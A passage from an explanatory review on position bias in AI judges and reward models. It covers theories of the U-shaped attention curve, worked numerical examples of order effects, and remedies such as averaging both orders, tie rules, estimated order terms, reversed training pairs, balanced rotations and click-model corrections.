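Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this kind of averaging to derive a U-shaped curve for models with many layers. The curve exists before any training and doesn't depend on position encoding, which is how a model keeps track of where tokens are. Many researchers had blamed the curve on a common form of position encoding that weakens the links between distant tokens. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the starting bias is impossible to train away.

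An earlier theory left out residual connections and predicted that, with enough layers, nearly all attention would end up on the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that this doesn't happen in large modern models. Its own account includes residual connections, which is a further reason to think they matter.

Training may also reward a U shape. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models on memory tasks and found that the pattern emerged when they had to both retrieve information from anywhere in a text and keep track of what came most recently. The researchers also disrupted attention sinks, early tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain, and concluded that these sinks help with tasks that require long-term memory.

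Attention can't be the only cause, because Mamba, a type of language model without attention, shows the same pattern. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) traces Mamba's good recall of early items to a small set of internal channels, and its good recall of late items to the way its memory fades. Like models with causal attention, Mamba processes text in order.

These theories don't directly predict a boost for the last candidate. In Chowdhury's model, the recovery occurs at the final token of the prompt, which often isn't part of the last candidate. In the plain product list, instructions for formatting the answer came after the last product. In the rubric experiment, the descriptions came near the end of the prompt, which might help explain why several judges favoured the last one. But those judges wrote feedback before giving a score, which put more text between the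 rubric and the decision. Researchers could test this by moving the instructions from before the candidates to after them and checking whether the last candidate loses its advantage.

### Skimming the middle or favouring the ends

An AI judge that makes poor use of the middle of its prompt doesn't necessarily prefer candidates at the ends. When there are only two responses, making poor use of one can still leave both positions with an equal share of wins. With three or more, the same weakness can by itself produce a U shape, in which the first and last candidates win more often than those between them.

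Suppose each of three candidates is equally likely to be good or poor, worth 1 or −1 point. A judge reads the first and last correctly but skims the middle one and gives it half its value, 0.5 or −0.5. The judge picks the candidate with the highest score. If either end is good, the middle one loses. If both ends are poor, the middle one wins, even if it is poor too. The middle candidate therefore wins 25 per cent of the time, and each end wins 37.5 per cent.

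The effect can be larger in longer lists. If a judge reads four of five candidates correctly and skims the other, the skimmed one wins only when all four are poor. That happens one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time, compared with a fair share of 20 per cent.

Another judge might read all three candidates correctly but add half a point to the first and last. The table compares how often the middle candidate wins.

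| Candidates | Skims the middle | Favours the ends | No position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| All poor | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Equally likely to be good or poor | 25% | 12.5% | 33% |

Both judges produce a U shape when quality varies, but they behave in opposite ways when all the candidates are poor, so testing strong and weak sets separately would help tell them apart. If the middle candidate wins more than its share of uniformly poor sets and less than its share of uniformly good ones, the judge is probably skimming. Real judges may combine the two behaviours, so the results are unlikely to be this clear.

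Measuring a model's attention isn't enough to show which positions it favours. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, models differed substantially in how they spread their attention over the candidates, but their choices still clustered near the start. Attention here is a technical measure of how much tokens draw on one another, and a model can draw heavily on a candidate's text and still reject it.

The shopping experiments could help separate the two explanations. Allouah and colleagues fitted a choice model in which price and ratings each have the same effect at every place in the list, so skimming would appear as a difference in how much the agent favours each place. They have published their data, so analysts could refit the model with a separate price effect for each place. A weaker price effect in the middle of the list would point to skimming.

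## How should position effects be removed from preference data?

The most useful step is to vary and record the order of responses while collecting the data. Developers can then average a judge's verdicts over both orders, or estimate the order effect and subtract it. If one kind of response nearly always comes first and nobody corrects for it, collecting more judgments makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

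### What a reward model learns from biased labels

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) excludes reward models from its tests of AI judges because most reward models score one response at a time, without any information about order. Position bias can still reach a reward model through the labels it is trained on.

Suppose raters compare responses from two equally good chatbots, M and N, and an order term of 0.4 gives the first response 60 per cent of the wins.

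| How often M comes first | M's win rate | Score gap in M's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

The reward model can fit M's wins only through features of the text. If M uses more headings than N, the reward model may learn to give headings higher scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores would use more of them. The second response's small lead in Wang and colleagues' data would have this effect only if some kind of response came second more often than others.

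When the order is balanced, the errors favour M as often as N, and what remains acts mainly as noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that neural networks can often learn well from labels with many random errors, but systematic errors push them in one direction, and ordinary training doesn't correct that. In its example, a shift in raters' preferences from 50 to 53 per cent adds about 0.12 to the score gap. The paper is about raters' states, but the same arithmetic applies to order.

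Some reward models read both responses together, so order can affect them directly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested one such model, RRM-7B, on pairs from an instruction-following benchmark. Its accuracy was 75.8 per cent in one order and 29.6 per cent in the other. The average is 52.7 per cent, little better than guessing.

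A test that always shows the better response first can make a judge that favors the first response look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues found this flaw in CALM, a published set of bias tests, and shuffled the order of the responses before using the tests.

A reward model that reads only one response can still be sensitive to the order of items within it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave reward models texts that contained several answer options, and every model showed a position bias, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent. DeBERTa, an older model, strongly favoured the last option. Balancing the order of whole responses would not correct this bias.

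### Averaging the two orders

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, so an unbiased judge would choose A 62.2 per cent of the time. The actual judge has an order term of 1.

| | A first | B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds that A wins | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that A wins | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% |

Averaging the two chances picks the right winner but understates its lead, because the average of 59.8 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 0.40 instead of the true 0.5. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.5 exactly, since the order term adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other. Cai and colleagues prove that, under this model, averaging the chances always keeps the right winner, but an order effect pulls the average towards 50 per cent.

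They also prove that averaged chances generally no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. With an order term of 1, the averaged chances imply a gap of 0.80 between A and B, 0.80 between B and C, and 1.67 between A and C, which is slightly more than the sum of the first two, 1.60. With an order term of 3, the first two gaps are 0.20 each and the gap between A and C is 0.54, about a third more than their sum.

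Averaging log-odds requires a probability from the judge in each order. A single verdict won't work because it amounts to a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, which has infinite log-odds. Jev and other typed decision models output probabilities, so the calculation is easy. With other judges, developers may be able to read the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B", or they can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

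An extreme order effect makes averages of both chances and log-odds unreliable. With an order term of 4.70, the size of Claude Haiku 4.5's on news summaries, A's chances in the example become 99.5 per cent in one order and 1.5 per cent in the other. They average 50.5 per cent, so A's lead almost disappears. The log-odds still average 0.5, but if the judge reports 99 per cent instead of 99.5, that average falls to 0.2.

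### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Extra judgments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | Labels are noisier, and leads look smaller |
| Both orders, with disagreements called ties | One per pair | Loses verdicts on close pairs |
| Both orders, averaging the log-odds | One per pair | Needs probabilities |
| Estimated order term | None, if the order varied | Usually assumes the same order effect for every pair |
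| Reversed copies of training pairs | None | Leaves wrong labels wrong |

Random order works well for human raters because judging a pair again costs as much as judging a new one, and a new pair usually improves a reward model more. For a single pair, however, showing each order equally often is more efficient. With the numbers above, random order would need about 25 per cent more judgments to estimate A's average win rate equally well.

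A common way to use both orders is to count a disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. In the example, if the verdicts are independent, A wins both 31 per cent of the time, B wins both 11 per cent of the time, and the verdicts disagree 58 per cent of the time. Counting each tie as half a win for each response again gives A 59.8 per cent.

If the pairs with disagreeing verdicts are dropped, A wins 73 per cent of the rest, which is a log-odds of 1, or twice the true gap. The order term cancels, because the odds of A winning both times rather than losing both are e^(0.5 + 1) × e^(0.5 − 1) = e^1. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would therefore learn gaps that are too large but in the right proportions. This requires some randomness in the verdicts. A judge with none would disagree with itself on every pair whose gap is smaller than its order term, so all those pairs would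 be dropped.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared single verdicts with this tie rule for five AI judges. The rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human labels. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

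Much of the contrast comes from how the benchmarks score ties. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as a mistake, while on MT-Bench a tie can match the human label. The LLMBar results show that the rule discards correct verdicts, not that it picks more wrong winners. A better prompt can reduce this loss. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8 per cent of pairs with the basic prompt, and on 12.5 per cent with a prompt that made it reason step by step and score the responses against a rubric.

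Judges sometimes change their verdicts after a swap for reasons unrelated to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts all changes as position bias and reports rates from 25.3 to 76.2 per cent for three small or inexpensive models. Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice, unchanged. When they swapped the responses, Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8 per cent of its verdicts, only about 6 percentage points more than when they repeated the prompt. Order had little effect beyond chance on the five AI judges from 2026 in their study, but it affected all eight typed decision models beyond chance.

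A judge's probabilities could reduce the need to judge every pair twice. In one test of Jev that Lukassen and colleagues cite, reversing the order changed 46 per cent of verdicts given with less than 60 per cent confidence, but only 3 of the 1,293 given with at least 90 per cent. A developer using Jev might repeat only the uncertain comparisons. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the use. Close pairs contribute little to a ranking of chatbots, but when a single verdict serves as a reward, any error directly affects training.

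### Why an order effect can be estimated

If a judge sees a pair of responses in only one order, a large quality gap and a large order effect can produce the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues show that judging the pair in both orders separates them. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the quality gap, and half the difference is the order effect. They also prove that you can't tell from forced choices how often a judge considers two responses equal, so developers who want to measure this need to allow ties.

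Xu and colleagues analyse a contrasting case, a judge's taste for elaborate answers. Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one by 0.5 in log-odds. The elaborate answer may be better by 0.5, or the two may be equally good and the judge likes elaboration. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 0.5 from the judge's taste for elaboration leaves every prediction the same.

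More data doesn't separate a taste for elaboration from answer quality. In 48 sets of answers, Xu and colleagues could change the assumed taste for elaboration, refit the quality scores and match the verdicts exactly as well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version did work, because it varies style while keeping quality fixed, much as swapping answers does for order. Majority voting over both orders didn't help against elaboration, as the judges found 61 per cent of the best answers with or without voting.

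*DIAL*, by Cai and colleagues, gives each AI judge its own order term. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders, then tested models on data with only 5 per cent of comparisons in the reverse order. With five order-sensitive judges, a model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting people's choices. The versions of *DIAL* with order terms stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. A judge without position bias may still disagree with people, so *DIAL* also uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust its scores.

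The order term also has to be estimated on the same task as the data being corrected. On answers to factual questions, Xu and colleagues' estimates for 15 judges ranged from −2.40 to 1.74. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate was 0.05, compared with −4.70 on news summaries. Yin and colleagues found that the position effect reverses with quality, and fitting separate terms to strong and weak pairs would allow for this.

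### Training on reversed pairs

Adding reversed copies of training pairs can help a model that reads both responses. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained such a model to write a justification and then name the better response. They added a copy of each training pair with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. The model scored 88.1 with the copies and 86.8 without them on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two responses.

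The gain came mainly from the hardest chat comparisons, where the score rose from 76.1 to 82.2. Scores for easier chat and for reasoning fell slightly. The copies also doubled the number of training examples, so balanced positions may not explain all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues' best model scored responses one at a time and reached 94.1. A reversed copy is a duplicate for such a model, because the penalty depends only on which response the rater chose.

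Copying each comparison with the order swapped also can't correct a wrong label. If a rater chose A only because it came first, the copy puts A second but keeps the label that A is better. A judge trained on both may lose any general preference for first place, but it will learn to prefer whatever distinguishes A.

Developers can also vary the order of responses while a judge is producing rewards. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* randomised the order, and its judge's results changed much less with order than those of RRM-7B. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge initially favoured the later response but moved towards choosing each position half the time during reinforcement learning. The balance still varied from batch to batch until the researchers added a correction for position.

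### Rotating longer lists

With k candidates, k rotated orders are enough to put each candidate in every position once. For four candidates, the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. But B comes immediately after A in three of them. If a decent answer looks worse right after an excellent one, an excellent A will lower B's ratings, and rotation doesn't correct this.

A better set of four orders is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each candidate still appears once in every position, and each also comes immediately after every other candidate once. With five candidates, the same balance takes ten orders. Randomising the order separately for every call is simpler and balances neighbours approximately over many lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* did this for its lists of five.

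Rotation can be unfair even when an item's neighbours don't affect how it is judged. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is 2 points better, and the three positions add 2, 1 and 0 points. The table gives the chances of being chosen.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |
| B, C, A | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| C, A, B | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| Average | 16.8% | 14.4% | 68.8% |

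A does better than B because C, the strongest rival, is last when A is first but in the middle when B is first. Using all six orders would remove the difference. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the three rotations would too, because each candidate then gets the same total bonus. As with pairs, this averaging requires probabilities.

### Why click corrections don't transfer directly

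Search companies often correct for position by dividing a result's click rate by the probability that users examine it. If half of users look at a result and 10 per cent of all users click on it, its estimated relevance is 0.10/0.5, or 20 per cent. Knyazev and colleagues explain that under the position-based model this approach is accurate on average only if the examination curve, which gives the probability of examination at each position, is right. More data does not remove the error from a wrong curve.

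Assuming that attention falls steadily down a list is risky when it rises at the end. In an invented example, all five results have a relevance of 20 per cent.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True examination | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Click rate | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Estimated relevance if the assumed curve falls to 0.2 at rank 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
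| Estimated relevance if the assumed curve levels off at 0.4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% |

Correcting with the curve that keeps falling makes the last result look two and a half times as relevant as it is. A search engine would promote it, then overrate whatever took its place at the bottom. A curve that levels off does less harm, but it underrates the fourth result and overrates the fifth. Real errors may be much smaller. In Gollapudi and Panigrahy's published curve, examination rises only from 0.29 to 0.31 at the end, so levelling it off at 0.30 would change the estimates by about 3 per cent.

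Analysts can avoid assuming a curve for how clicks vary with rank by predicting clicks on a result at each rank only from times when that result appeared there. Knyazev and colleagues note that this tends to introduce less bias but makes the estimates noisier, especially when the search engine rarely moves its results.

Dividing by examination doesn't suit forced choices, because a response can win without the rater reading it. Position also multiplies the odds of winning rather than the probability. With an order term of 1, equally good responses win 73.1 per cent of the time when first and 26.9 per cent when second. Dividing A's win rates in the earlier example by these figures gives 1.12 and 1.40, which differ and can't be probabilities because they exceed 1. Dividing A's odds by e when it is first (4.48/e) and multiplying them by e when it is second (0.61 × e) gives about 1.65 both times,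 a log-odds of 0.5. This is equivalent to subtracting the order term from the log-odds.

A related correction can balance a lopsided set of comparisons. If M came first in 80 per cent of them, an analyst can divide each of those votes by 0.8 and each of the others by 0.2, so that both orders count equally. In the example with M and N, M's win rates of 60 and 40 per cent then average 50 per cent, as they should. But the result is noisier, because each vote from the rarer order counts four times as much as a vote from the other. The method can't work if M always came first.
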